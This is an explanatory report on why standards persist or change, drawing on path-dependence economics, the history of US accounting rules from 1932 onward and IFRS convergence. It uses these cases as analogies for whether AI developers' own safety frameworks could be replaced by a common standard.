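A company can also have good reasons to keep its own standard that don't depend on anyone else's choice, such as money it has already spent. Liebowitz and Margolis point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that a firm will keep using old equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running the replacement.

For example, a developer's own testing system might cost $3 million a year to run. A common system might cost $6 million to build, last four years, and cost $2 million a year to run, for an average of $3.5 million a year. The developer would therefore keep its own system. A new company that had to spend $6 million to build either system would choose the common one because it costs less to run.

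Staff habits can have the same effect. Heffernan, who studies rules within individual firms, treats a firm's routines as a possible source of rigidity. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?*, compares an organization's information channels and codes to long-lived machinery. Employees learn what a rating means, who must be told about it and what happens next. Under a new standard they have to learn this again, and they are likely to make more mistakes while they do.

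Contracts can make a standard hard to replace. The wine merchant from the first section made a profit of $100 under one accounting method and $60 under another. If a bank loan required a profit of at least $80, switching from the first method to the second could put the merchant in default even if the business itself stayed the same. The merchant would have to renegotiate the loan before switching.

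A standard named in law is even harder to change, because a legislature or regulator has to act. This difficulty is sometimes deliberate. Liebowitz and Margolis cite the economist Oliver Williamson's observation that the parties to a political bargain may make it hard to change so that nobody can easily back out.

Governments may also defend a local standard for the sake of its users. *Rational Incompatibility with International Product Standards* models a country that imports a technology and whose consumers would have to pay to switch standards. The country's government can value the local standard even more than the local manufacturer does, and may put up trade barriers to protect it.

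Finally, some people earn their living from a standard. Typing schools taught QWERTY, and auditors, consultants and examiners specialize in particular accounting rules. A new standard makes some of their knowledge obsolete. They have more reason to fight the change than most users have to support it, since each user gains only a little.

### Does lock-in mean that people chose badly?

Liebowitz and Margolis object that economists too often treat persistence as evidence of a mistake. If the costs of switching exceed the benefits, people are right to keep the old standard, even one they would not choose if they were starting over. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, the term for processes in which earlier events shape later outcomes.

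In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Northern and Southern would be in this position if the common framework were worth exactly as much as their own.

In second-degree path dependence, people make a reasonable choice with the information they have, then regret it when they learn that another would have been better. By then, it may cost too much to change. Liebowitz and Margolis do not consider this inefficient, because nobody could have known better at the time of the choice.

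Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error in which people know of a better option that they could feasibly reach, now or at the time of the original choice, but do not take it. Northern and Southern seem to be making this error, since each would gain 1 if they switched together, but the table leaves out the cost of negotiating and enforcing an agreement. They would be right to stay if that cost exceeded their combined gain of 2, but would be wasting an opportunity if it were 0.5.

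Liebowitz and Margolis think such waste is rare because somebody can usually profit from ending it. In Arthur's example, a company that owned technology B could pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each. After that, B would match A without further payments. The payments would total 90, while 100 adopters would gain a total of 1,750 from B, compared with 1,450 from A. The company could recover its money by charging later adopters.

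The main historical case is the home video recorder. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. The rival VHS format arrived there in the summer of 1977 with larger cassettes, which allowed longer recordings. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by 1983 Betamax's share of the world market had fallen to 12%. Betamax lost to a rival that customers preferred, despite its early lead and growing network of users.

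The keyboard case is weaker than David's paper suggests. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. If retraining paid off that quickly, it is hard to see why so few employers did it. David answers that typists could take their new skills to another employer, but a typist would have had to stay only about two weeks for the employer to recover the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis argued in 1990 that the history did not support David's account. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient solutions to the problems of their time.

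These objections do not rule out lock-in for safety standards. Sony and its rivals owned their formats and could expect to profit from winning. The sponsor of a common safety test would probably find it much harder to charge later users enough to compensate early ones for adopting it. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, found no empirical support for harmful lock-in in private markets but accepted that less is known about other settings. Rules that governments write or endorse are among those settings.

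David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that the critics had misread the term "lock-in". David and Arthur used it to mean a stable situation, good or bad, that people leave only after an outside shock. David also argued that third-degree path dependence, as defined, is almost impossible to find, because rational people would already have made any change that would benefit everyone even after all the costs of arranging it.

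David's more practical point is that a test based only on today's options misses costs that people could have avoided. Suppose a switch would now gain 8 and cost 10, so staying is the right choice today. If the same switch would have cost 2 five years ago, the delay has wasted an opportunity worth 6. David adds that the critics pay little attention to government action, although the state can sometimes arrange a change that private parties cannot. Such action may not always be worth the expense.

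People also keep repairing bad standards, which makes the damage harder to see. Before 2000, companies spent heavily on fixing old software whose date format threatened to fail. Economists count such repairs as productive investment, but David regards part of the expense as a delayed cost of earlier decisions.

David thinks the usual lesson is to keep options open for longer and gather more information before anyone makes a hard-to-reverse commitment, and does not conclude that governments should pick winners. For AI safety, this is another reason not to impose a common test too early. But waiting keeps a regulator's options open only if the companies' own frameworks don't become harder to replace in the meantime.

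### From keyboards to accounting rules

Investors can compare more companies when more of them use the same accounting rules, so each country that adopts a standard makes it more useful to the next. Governance Across Borders' *Codifying Power in the Transnational Arena* (2009) compares the IASB's standards with Microsoft Windows on this basis, and notes that growth in the number of users makes a single dominant standard more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

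In the economic theory that Meeks and Swann (2009) survey in *Accounting standards and the economics of standards*, one standard for everyone is the better outcome only in special circumstances. They explain that standards can support trust, innovation and the division of labor, but also impose compliance costs and can keep new competitors out. *Globalized Securities Markets and Accounting* favors competition between accounting systems because separate systems can suit local conditions and leave room for experiments, even though they make companies harder to compare.

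Meeks and Swann find the clearest net benefits for small economies that replace unusual national rules with international ones. The two-company game suggests why. Staying might be worth 5 to a large country, whose own standard already covers many companies and investors, but only 3 to a small country, whose standard covers few. With the other values unchanged, the small country would switch if it were more than 25% sure that others would, while the large country would need to be more than 75% sure. Ramanna and Sletten found evidence that the benefits of joining a larger network helped explain why countries, especially smaller ones, adopted IFRS.

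A large country may gain too little from switching standards to justify the transition. According to George Mason University's *Does the world need a ‘universal language’ of accounting?* (2025), US GAAP and IFRS are of roughly equal quality, so moving from one to the other might not be worthwhile. If that is right, US GAAP survives at least partly because keeping it is a sensible choice. A large AI developer with a good framework of its own could also have sensible reasons to keep it.

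### Five signs of lock-in

Because a standard can survive simply by being good, its age is poor evidence of lock-in. Five other signs are easier to check.

1. The standard has few substantive revisions. Only changes that could alter a decision count, such as a new threshold, test or required response. A company can reissue a document every month and leave all of these alone. This is weak evidence by itself, since users also have little reason to revise a standard that works.

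2. Switching costs are rising. These include rebuilding software, retraining staff and losing the ability to compare new results with old ones. The trend matters more than the level: a switch that is expensive but getting cheaper suggests that lock-in is weakening.

3. Outside rules cite the standard. Laws, loan agreements, insurance policies and purchasing rules can all do this. The wording is important, because a law that requires every company to have some framework leaves each free to replace its own, while a law that names a particular test does not.

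4. Intermediaries have built their business on it. Auditors, testing firms, software vendors and trainers may depend on one standard for their income. Those that can work with several are a different matter, since they may make switching easier.

5. Users have tried to leave and failed. This is the most direct evidence, because it shows that at least some of them wanted something else. The reason for the failure still needs checking. If they went back because the alternative was worse, they were not locked in. If they gave up because the conversion cost too much or because nobody else would move, they were.

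## How did American companies' own accounting methods become a national standard?

American companies once chose their own accounting methods, much as AI developers now write their own safety frameworks. A federal regulator and three private boards took about 40 years to produce the current US system, which still lets some companies choose between methods that lead to very different reported profits.

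### Accounting before 1933

Before 1933, no federal agency regulated listed companies' accounts, and state laws rarely required companies to give shareholders audited accounts, as Zeff explains in *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting* (2021). Many companies did not disclose their sales. In 1909 one accountant complained that lawyers had to follow the Supreme Court while each accountant was "a law unto himself", according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Status of GAAP*. The Federal Reserve's 1917 bulletin, *Uniform Accounting*, still left most choices to the accountant's judgment.

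By the end of the 1920s, the New York Stock Exchange had persuaded most of its listed companies to have their accounts audited, but many still published financial statements with little detail and often left out the income statement, according to Zeff's *Evolution of US Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) 1929-2004*.

After the crash of 1929, J. M. B. Hoxsey, an official at the Exchange, was concerned that companies used different accounting methods for the same kind of transaction. George O. May, the senior partner of the audit firm Price, Waterhouse & Co., feared that the government would take over accounting, and he also opposed making every company use the same methods. The two sides agreed to cooperate, and the American Institute of Accountants, a professional body, set up a committee of senior partners from the six largest audit firms, with May as chair.

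### The 1932 proposal

The committee sent the Exchange its proposal in September 1932, in a letter that appears in the American Institute of Accountants' *Audits of Corporate Accounts* (1934). The committee admitted that the choice of method could matter a great deal. The yearly charge for wear on a factory could vary by 100% or more. Most companies valued unsold goods at the lower of cost or market price, but how they applied this rule often determined whether they reported a profit or a loss.

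Suppose a company holds two items that cost $100 each. One would now sell for $80 and the other for $130. If the company applies the rule to each item, it values the goods at $80 + $100 = $180. If it applies the rule to both together, it values them at $200, because their total cost of $200 is below their market price of $210. The second approach makes the company's profit $20 higher.

The committee considered two solutions. The first was for an authority to choose a detailed set of rules and make them binding, as regulators had largely done for railroads. The committee called the arguments against doing this for industrial companies "overwhelming". It preferred the second, which was to let each company choose its own methods within broad limits, as long as it disclosed them and applied them consistently. It argued that the choice of method mattered little to investors if they knew what it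 was and could rely on the company not to change it quietly. Without consistency, the company in the example could value its goods separately in January and together in December, and report a gain of $20 without selling anything.

Under the proposal, each company would write a statement of its methods detailed enough to guide its accounting department. The board of directors would adopt the statement, which would then bind the company's accounting officers. The company would give a copy to the Exchange and to any shareholder who asked, and would announce any important change. Auditors would report whether the accounts followed the company's own methods. California similarly requires AI developers to publish and follow their own frameworks.

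The broad limits were five principles, most of them aimed at practices that inflated profits. For example, a company generally could not count a profit until it had made a sale, and it could not count a subsidiary's earnings from before it bought the subsidiary as its own. It also had to show loans to its officers separately. The principles did not cover how to spread the cost of a factory over time or how to value unsold goods.

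The proposal would have helped investors compare a company with its own past, but it would have done much less to help them compare two companies, which was Hoxsey's concern. Nine leading audit firms acknowledged this in a letter to the Exchange in February 1933. They wrote that if an auditor confirmed that a client followed accepted practices, the auditor's other clients would not necessarily use similar or equally cautious ones, even in the same industry.

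The Exchange adopted parts of the plan. From July 1933 it required audited accounts from companies applying for a listing. That October its listing committee concluded that all listed companies should follow the five principles or at least disclose any departure. In January 1934 it approved a standard audit report, in which the auditor gave an opinion on whether the accounts "fairly present, in accordance with accepted principles of accounting", the company's position and results. But the Exchange never put the main proposal into effect, as Zeff notes, so auditors were judging accounts against "accepted principles" that mostly had not been written down.

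### Who would decide which methods were acceptable?

Congress soon gave the federal government more power than the Exchange had ever had. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies to file a balance sheet and a profit and loss statement when they registered new securities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and let it prescribe the methods companies used in their reports.

The SEC could have written a uniform rulebook itself, but Carman Blough, its first chief accountant, argued that it had neither the time nor the resources. Blough also said in 1937 that it was "difficult to name many principles that are generally accepted", so the SEC had little to copy.

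In April 1938 a divided SEC reached a compromise, described in the SEC Historical Society's *Substantial Authoritative Support*. If a company used a method without "substantial authoritative support", the SEC would presume that its accounts were misleading, even if the company had disclosed the method. If the method had such support but the SEC preferred another, the company could keep its method and disclose the difference, unless the SEC had already published its view. Disclosure alone was no longer enough, although it largely would have been under May's proposal. But two conflicting methods could both have authoritative support.

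The SEC's chief accountant pressed the institute to provide that support, and in 1939 the institute's Committee on Accounting Procedure began to issue bulletins. The members worked part-time with a small research staff, and they often approved several methods where companies already differed. In 1947 they accepted three ways of valuing inventory. Two were the wine merchant's methods from the first section, which gave profits of $100 and $60. The third, average cost, would have given $80.

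Tax law made the $60 method especially hard to remove. Zeff explains that Congress had allowed companies to use it for their taxes only if they also used it in their published reports. The method lowers taxable profit when prices are rising, so banning it in published reports would have raised many companies' taxes unless Congress also changed the law.

Leonard Spacek, the managing partner of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, criticized the committee's tolerance. In 1959 the institute, by then called the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), replaced the committee with the Accounting Principles Board, which was also part-time. FASB took over in 1973 with full-time members, a larger budget and independence from the institute. That year, the SEC officially expressed support for the private standard-setter for the first time.

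The SEC had good reasons to leave the work to a private board. Leonard Savoie, who oversaw the Accounting Principles Board for the institute, wrote that the arrangement let the SEC keep a small accounting staff while the board took almost all the criticism. Charles Horngren, who served on the board for five years, said it had a reputation for timidity because it could not be sure the SEC would back it. Two disputes show he had reason to worry.

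### The investment tax credit

In October 1962 Congress introduced a tax credit for companies that bought new equipment, which the Kennedy administration hoped would stimulate the economy. Accountants disagreed about when the benefit should appear in a company's profit.

Suppose a company received a $100,000 credit for a machine with a ten-year life. The law also reduced the company's later tax deductions for the machine by $100,000. At the tax rate of 52%, the company would pay $52,000 more tax over the ten years, so the credit was worth a net $48,000.

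The company could spread this benefit over the life of the machine, adding $4,800 a year to its profit. It could report the $48,000 at once, which accountants called the 48–52% method. Or it could report the full $100,000 at once and then $5,200 less profit in each of the ten years because of the extra tax. The company would pay the same tax at the same time in all three cases.

In December 1962 the Accounting Principles Board voted 14 to 6 to require companies to spread the benefit of the investment tax credit over time, with an exception for regulated industries. Four dissenters came from the eight largest audit firms, and three of those four announced that their firms would not comply, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Investment Credit Fiasco*. Government and industry also protested, arguing that companies would have less incentive to invest if they could not report the benefit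 immediately. The tax saving was the same either way, so these critics were assuming that managers cared about reported profit as well as cash.

Within weeks, the SEC decided not to make spreading the only acceptable method. Its chief accountant explained in *Accounting Treatment of Investment Tax Credit on Corporate Financial Statements* (Barr, 1963) that the SEC would accept either spreading or the 48–52% method, and would let only regulated industries recognize the full credit immediately. Historians often describe the decision more broadly, as allowing companies to report the whole credit at once. The SEC was responding to what it called substantial diversity of opinion, including among the members of the board.

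In 1964 Congress removed the reduction in later deductions, so the full $100,000 in the example became a real saving and the reason for the 48–52% compromise disappeared. In March of that year the board accepted immediate recognition of the full saving. Spacek, a board member, dissented angrily. He wrote that neither the board nor the SEC had expressed any concern for investors, and that the board was approving the type of accounting that had led to the crisis of 1929.

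The board tried and failed again in 1967. In 1971 it drafted a rule that would have required companies to spread the credit, based on a bill the House of Representatives had just passed (AICPA's *Proposed APB opinion* (1971)). Congress then added a provision to the final law that prevented anyone, including the SEC, from requiring a particular method for the credit in accounts under federal regulation.

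### Oil, gas and dry wells

FASB had more staff and independence than its predecessor, but it suffered a similar defeat over oil and gas. To get reliable data on the country's energy supply, Congress directed the SEC in 1975 to establish accounting practices for producers and allowed it to rely on FASB, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Oil and Gas*. About half of the producers used a method called successful efforts, and the rest used full cost.

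The two methods differ mainly in how a producer accounts for a dry well. Under successful efforts, it deducts the cost from profit immediately. Under full cost, it treats dry wells as part of the cost of finding oil and spreads that cost over the years in which its productive wells operate.

Suppose a new company drills four exploratory wells for $10 million each. Three are dry. The fourth earns $8 million a year after running costs for ten years, starting in the year of drilling.

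Under successful efforts, the company deducts $30 million for the dry wells in the first year. It spreads the $10 million for the productive well over ten years, at $1 million a year. Under full cost, it spreads the entire $40 million over ten years, at $4 million a year.

| Profit | Successful efforts | Full cost |
|---|---|---|
| First year | −$23 million | $4 million |
| Each of the next nine years | $7 million | $4 million |
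| Ten-year total | $40 million | $40 million |

If the company drilled four more wells every year with the same results, it would report a higher profit under full cost for the first nine years. From the tenth year, its profit would be the same under both methods, because it would deduct $40 million a year either way. The choice therefore matters most to a company that is still growing.

Small producers generally used full cost, and they feared that changing methods would make their profits lower and more volatile, which would make it harder to raise money for exploration. Large companies had less reason to worry, though the method could affect their figures too. Shell, which used successful efforts, found in a study that full cost would increase its profit but reduce its rate of return on shareholders' equity, according to a 1977 survey by GAO, Congress's auditing agency.

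In December 1977 FASB required every producer to use successful efforts. It reasoned that a company should record a cost as an asset only if the cost will bring an identifiable future benefit, and that a dry well brings none. Critics replied that a company cannot find oil without drilling some dry wells, so investors should judge the return on the whole drilling program.

Critics also objected that successful efforts accounting could give different results for the same exploration, as the Department of Justice (1978) explained in comments to the SEC. Suppose a company drills ten wells in one field and only one finds oil. If that is the first well, the company can treat the other nine as development of a known field and spread their cost over time. If it is the last, the company has to deduct the cost of the first nine immediately, even though it spent the same amount and found the same oil.

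The department was mainly concerned with competition. A 1975 law required the SEC to avoid unnecessary burdens on competition, and the department argued that before adopting FASB's rule, the SEC would have to show that successful efforts gave investors better information, that the change would not harm competition, or that any harm was necessary. The department also pointed out that the SEC could limit the common method to reports to the Department of Energy. That would have given Congress its data without changing the accounts that investors saw.

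Small producers meanwhile took their case to the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Energy and Congress. The SEC sided against FASB in August 1978 and allowed both methods. It also said it wanted to develop a third, based on the current value of oil and gas reserves. The audit committee of Standard Oil of California called this idea "radical, untested and impractical".

FASB suspended its requirement in February 1979. In 1982 it wrote detailed disclosure requirements for oil and gas companies, which the SEC accepted. Companies would choose a method and tell investors more about it, which was close to what May had proposed 50 years earlier. In 1986 the SEC's chief accountant tried to move toward requiring successful efforts, but the SEC rejected the plan, and both methods remain in use.

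Cortese (2011), in *Standardising oil and gas accounting in the US in the 1970s*, concludes that the industry captured the regulatory process and got the outcome it wanted. This explanation fits the sequence of events but leaves out some of the SEC's motives. Only about half of the industry used full cost, the Justice Department had raised its own objections, and the SEC preferred a third method that at least one large producer strongly opposed. The small producers' campaign probably worked partly because experts still disagreed about which method was better.

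### Why companies kept their options

Small oil producers expected to lose from a common method even if every other company adopted it, whereas Northern and Southern in the previous section would both have gained from a common framework. A deadline or a promise to protect the first company to adopt the method would not have removed the small producers' expected loss. Someone would have had to compensate them, persuade them that they were wrong about the effects, or overrule them.

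The companies that expected to lose also found allies in government who had goals other than informing investors. Officials who wanted more investment supported immediate recognition of the tax credit. Small producers could present full cost as a way to encourage exploration and protect competition. Comparable accounts might have benefited investors, but each would have gained only a little.

Neither board could enforce its decision without the SEC. In 1963, a split within the accounting profession made it easier for the SEC to accept alternatives. Even if the SEC had supported the board, Congress might have intervened, as it did in 1971. An authority can make a standard binding by endorsing it, but whether it does so may depend on the legislature.

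Opposition does not always succeed. In 1995, FASB gave in to industry and Congress and dropped a plan to make companies deduct the cost of employee stock options, but it succeeded in 2004 despite heavy opposition (Zeff, 2025). *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* describes 35 cases of lobbying in the United States, in Britain and at the international standard-setter since the 1940s. Zeff finds that critics of American standards have increasingly turned to Congress. His collection shows that these campaigns are common, but it covers only cases in which someone lobbied, so it cannot show what share of all proposed standards they defeat.

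### Slow unification or tolerated difference?

There is a good case that American accounting did become more uniform, though slowly. In the 1920s, an investor might not have been able to find out a company's sales. By the mid-1970s, listed companies had to file financial statements with a federal agency, a full-time board wrote the standards, and a company could no longer excuse an unsupported method by disclosing it. Even the failed attempt to unify oil and gas accounting led to better disclosure.

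But the national standards sometimes allowed more than one method. The Committee on Accounting Procedure accepted three inventory methods in 1947, and the Accounting Principles Board gave up on a common treatment of the tax credit in 1964. From 1934 the SEC had the legal power to impose common methods, but in both disputes described here it used its authority to preserve companies' choice of method.

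Unification went furthest on audits, disclosure and who writes the rules. Progress on measurement was much less even, especially where a common method would have made some companies look less profitable. For example, an investor comparing two oil producers today still has to check how each accounts for its dry wells.

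## What did the drive for one world accounting standard achieve?

American standard-setters could not get the country's oil producers to use one accounting method. In 1973 an international committee set out to write accounting standards for the whole world. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards of its successor, the IASB. The United States does not. A joint effort to align American and international rules began in 2002 and succeeded on only some topics.

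### Early standards with many options

In June 1973, accountancy bodies founded the International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC). They came from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, the United States, and Britain and Ireland. By November 1998 the committee had 143 member bodies in 103 countries, according to the IASC. The members were professional associations, not governments, so the committee depended on others to put its standards into force.

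The International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC) had issued 25 standards by 1987. As FASB (2020) explains, these were mostly distilled from existing practices around the world, so they often allowed several treatments of the same transaction. That made them easier for countries to accept, but a company could sometimes comply without changing its accounting.

The early international standards accepted two methods of reporting profit on a long construction contract. A builder that would earn a $90 million profit on a three-year contract, doing a third of the work each year, could report $30 million a year as the work progressed, or nothing for two years and then $90 million on completion.

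In January 1989 the committee proposed to remove many of these choices. Its draft covered 29 issues, and the general aim was to allow only one treatment for similar transactions. Where two treatments remained, the committee would name one as preferred. A company that used the other would have to show what its profit and shareholders' equity would have been under the preferred one, a form of reconciliation.

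More than 160 organizations and individuals sent comments. Almost all supported greater comparability, but many objected to particular proposals, according to the IASC's *Comparability of Financial Statements* (1990). The committee kept 21 of the 29 proposals without major changes, revised three and postponed five. It dropped the compulsory reconciliation after many objections and only encouraged companies to publish one.

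If the builder could estimate the contract's outcome reliably, it would no longer have a choice and would have to report profit as the work progressed. But some of the 21 proposals still allowed two treatments. A company with an office building that cost $10 million and is now worth $15 million could still report either figure, and the committee did not think it feasible to remove that option in the foreseeable future.

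### What "compatible" meant

When the IASB replaced the committee in 2001, few countries had adopted the international standards. Many more soon did, largely because the European Union decided in 2002 to require them for listed companies from 2005. The United States already had a full set of standards and a well-funded board to maintain it, so the IASB tried convergence there instead of adoption.

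In *The Norwalk Agreement* (2002), reached in Norwalk, Connecticut, on September 18, 2002, FASB and the IASB pledged their best efforts to make their existing standards "fully compatible as soon as is practicable" and to keep them compatible afterward. They planned to remove a set of individual differences quickly, with proposals for at least some of them in 2003. They would address any differences that remained at the start of 2005 through larger joint projects, but they set no date for finishing.

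The agreement did not define "fully compatible". Paul Pacter, a former IASB member, writes in the Journal of Accountancy's *What have IASB and FASB convergence efforts achieved?* (2013) that people generally took the phrase to mean that a company following US GAAP would also comply with IFRS. The two sets of rules did not have to be identical.

The boards' later rules on takeovers show how much room this left for differences. For example, a company might pay $80 million for 80% of a business. The whole business is worth $100 million, and its identifiable assets, minus its debts, are worth $60 million. The buyer records the extra value as an asset called goodwill. US GAAP requires it to record the full $40 million of goodwill ($100 million − $60 million). IFRS allows it to record either the full amount or only its 80% share, $32 million.

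Compatible rules can spare companies some work without making their accounts comparable. An American buyer that records $40 million complies with both standards on this point, so it does not need a second calculation. But a European buyer may record $32 million for an identical takeover, which makes the two companies harder for investors to compare.

### Deadlines and missed deadlines

If either FASB or the IASB clearly had the better rule, the other board was supposed to adopt it. If both rules were poor, the boards would write a new one together. They converged eight standards in the first four years, according to Arnold's *A Tale of Two Standard Setters*, an account of a discussion between the boards' chairs at the time, Robert Herz of FASB and David Tweedie of the IASB. By 2006 there was concern about how long the work was taking, and the SEC advised the boards that they needed to agree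 only on principles, not on every word.

That February the boards set goals for 2008 in *A Roadmap for Convergence between IFRSs and US GAAP* (2006). They listed ten topics for quick fixes and set modest goals for 11 larger areas. They expected to issue converged rules or guidance in only two of these areas, business combinations and the measurement of fair value (roughly, market value). In six others they aimed only to publish a document for comment. For leases and intangible assets, they would decide whether and when to start a project.

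The boards said openly that they could fulfill their part of the plan by making "measurable progress" on common standards without completing them. The plan was meant to let foreign companies that used IFRS stop reconciling their results to US GAAP, and the SEC dropped that requirement in November 2007. The boards had therefore helped secure a saving for companies before finishing most of the common standards.

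Progress on the quick fixes was slow. FASB and IASB's *Completing the February 2006 Memorandum of Understanding* (2008) shows that by September 2008 the boards had completed three of the ten topics and part of a fourth. They had postponed two, government grants and the impairment of assets. They also set 2011 as the new target for several larger projects, including revenue, leases and the distinction between debt and equity.

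In October 2009 the FASB and IASB agreed to intensify their work on the major projects (*FASB, IASB recommit to IFRS MoU*). A year later they put off four projects, including the one on debt and equity. Revenue and leases were still unfinished in early 2013, more than a year after the target year had ended. The revenue standard came out in May 2014.

### Results by project

In the Journal of Accountancy's *Results of Convergence* (2013), Pacter rated 37 topics and judged 15 of them "not converged", though he noted some progress on two of those. He called the ratings subjective, and he himself thought countries should adopt IFRS outright. Still, his list is useful because it separates topics that people often group together as "convergence".

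The table starts from his ratings and adds what happened later.

| Topic | Early 2013 | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Segment reporting (results by line of business) | Converged: the IASB had adopted the US standard with minor changes | FASB required more detail from 2024, and the IASB did not follow |
| Revenue | Joint draft with the same substance | Joint standard in May 2014 |
| Leases | Unfinished | Both boards put most leases on the balance sheet, but they spread the expense differently |
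| Loan losses | Same principle, with different methods emerging | Separate standards |
| Insurance | Unfinished, with a prospect of partial success | The boards were going separate ways by 2014 |

The greatest success was the joint standard on revenue, a figure that matters to almost every company. The standard replaced more than 200 separate American pronouncements. The finance magazine CFO reported in 2014 that the chairs of both boards seemed to regard it as the high point of their work.

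The boards agreed on how leases should appear on the balance sheet but not on how they should affect profit. Previously, a company could rent a fleet of trucks for years without showing the obligation as a debt. Both boards decided to put leases longer than 12 months on the balance sheet. But for the company renting the asset, FASB kept two types of lease, while the IASB treated all leases alike.

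If a company signs a three-year lease with payments of $100,000 at the end of each year and an interest rate of 10%, the payments are worth about $249,000 at the start, so the company records a debt of that size under either standard. If it counts as an operating lease under FASB's rules, the expense is $100,000 a year. Under IFRS, the company spreads the $249,000 evenly over three years and adds interest on the remaining debt. Its total expense is about $108,000 in the first year, $100,000 in the second and $92,000 in the third. The expense adds up to $300,000 in both cases, but first-year profit is about $8,000 lower under IFRS.

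People can therefore disagree about whether lease accounting converged. CFA Institute (2024), an association of investment professionals, counts it among the successes. An investor who mainly wants to know a company's debts would probably agree, while one who compares yearly profits still has to adjust for the difference.

Some joint projects undid earlier agreement. According to Pacter, the boards' lease standards were broadly converged before the boards began to improve them. Their rules on hedging, the use of financial contracts to offset risks, were also largely aligned until the IASB wrote a new standard. The two boards had also used the same approach to estimate the return on a pension plan's investments until the IASB changed its own. If a plan held $1 billion, and FASB's approach gave a return of 7% while the IASB's gave 4%, the company would count $70 million toward its profit under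 FASB's standard and $40 million under the IASB's.

Convergence could also make a rule worse. During the financial crisis, the IASB quickly changed its rules to let banks reclassify some assets and stop reporting them at market value. US GAAP already allowed this, so the change brought the two standards closer. Pacter thought most people would not call it an improvement. He did consider the IASB's separate hedging standard a significant improvement, even though it did not converge with US GAAP. Counting matching rules is therefore a poor way to judge whether investors got better information.

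### A fivefold difference on the same loan

Under the old rules, a bank generally recorded a loan loss only after it had evidence that the loss had occurred. After the crisis, both boards decided that banks should record losses they expected. Although the boards agreed on this principle, and finance ministers and regulators urged them to write a common standard, they issued different ones.

When a bank makes an ordinary loan, IFRS requires it to set aside an allowance for losses from possible defaults in the next 12 months. US GAAP requires an allowance for losses over the whole life of the loan. In both cases the bank multiplies the loan amount by the chance of default and by the share it would lose in a default.

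For a loan of $1,000 with a 1% chance of default within a year, a 5% chance over its life and a 40% loss on default, the first-day allowances are as follows, ignoring the discounting of future losses:

- IFRS: $1,000 × 1% × 40% = $4
- US GAAP: $1,000 × 5% × 40% = $20

A bank that made $10 billion of such loans would set aside $40 million under IFRS and $200 million under US GAAP. Its reported profit before tax would be $160 million lower under US GAAP, even though the loans and the bank's expectations about them were the same.

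The gap can close if a loan becomes riskier. Under IFRS, a bank has to switch to lifetime losses when the risk of default has increased significantly since it made the loan. Suppose the borrower loses a major customer, and the chance of default over the rest of the loan rises to 20%. Both standards now require an allowance of $1,000 × 20% × 40% = $80. The bank adds $76 to its allowance under IFRS and $60 under US GAAP.

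Both methods have drawbacks. Under the American method, a growing bank must record losses on new loans before it has earned the interest that is supposed to cover them. Under the international method, banks record more of the loss later, so their recorded losses rise more sharply when conditions worsen. Banks using IFRS must also judge when an increase in risk is "significant", so two of them could start recording lifetime losses on the same loan at different times.

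The hypothetical AI developers Northern and Southern had a similar problem with their number of attempts. In both cases, the agreed general rule left open a measurement setting that could change the result severalfold.

### How many jurisdictions use IFRS, and how many alter it?

The IASB did much better outside the United States. In 2018, 144 of 166 jurisdictions required IFRS for all or most listed companies and financial institutions, according to *Use of IFRS Standards around the world* (2018) by the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the IASB. The foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still gives the number as "more than 140", which suggests that rapid growth is over.

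Those 144 jurisdictions produced only 47% of world economic output, because the United States, China, Japan and India were not among them. By 2016, however, China had brought its national standards substantially into line with IFRS, India had done so with modifications, and Japan let listed companies choose among four sets of standards, including IFRS. The number of Japanese companies using IFRS or with announced plans to do so rose from 10 in December 2012 to 128 in March 2016, and those 128 made up about 27% of the Tokyo market by value.

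A little more than half of the domestic companies listed on the world's main stock exchanges use IFRS. IFAC's *How Many Listed Companies Use IFRS Standards?* cites an IFRS Foundation analysis that found more than 25,000 users among about 48,000 domestic companies on 85 exchanges.

There is no equally current count of jurisdictions that alter the standards. The most detailed list is in the IFRS Foundation's *The Global Financial Reporting Language* (2016), which covers 143 jurisdictions and calls modifications "rare". The foundation compiled the list partly to rebut claims that many national versions existed, so the word "rare" deserves some caution. The list names 13 jurisdictions, besides the European Union, that had changed the standards, left some out or fallen behind on updates, and it mentions several others without naming them.

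These changes varied greatly in importance. Macedonia, Myanmar and Venezuela used versions that were six to eight years old, yet the foundation still counted them among the jurisdictions that required IFRS. Pakistan had not adopted the main standard on financial instruments for its banks. The EU had removed part of the same standard. This exception applied in many countries, but fewer than two dozen of the EU's roughly 8,000 listed companies used it.

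Some local changes disappeared because the IASB changed its own rules. Several jurisdictions had let plantation owners treat their trees more like machinery instead of revaluing them at market prices every year. In 2014 the IASB accepted this treatment for plants that bear crops year after year. Other differences lasted much longer. In 2016 Canada still let companies with regulated prices, such as utilities, use US GAAP while the IASB worked on its own standard. A list of briefings in ISCA's *Contributions from Ernst & Young LLP* shows that the board issued that standard, IFRS 20, in 2026.

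### Old habits under new rules

Countries that adopt IFRS in full may still produce different accounts, because IFRS contains options. Large listed companies in Australia, Britain, France, Germany and Spain used these options differently in their first years under IFRS. Most had switched in 2005 or 2006, although some German companies had switched earlier. In their 2008 and 2009 accounts, their choices still followed clear national patterns.

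The patterns changed somewhat over time. British and Australian companies made few changes after the switch. French and Spanish companies made more, and changed more policies in the years after the switch than at the switch itself. Nearly all of these later changes moved away from what the old national rules had required.

Pensions account for some of this movement. Fifteen companies, 11 French and four Spanish, began to report certain gains and losses on their pension plans outside their main profit figure, 13 of them in 2006 or 2007. Managers may have kept the methods they knew at first and later learned what else the new rules allowed. They may also have copied competitors or responded to changes in the markets, so the timing alone does not show why they switched.

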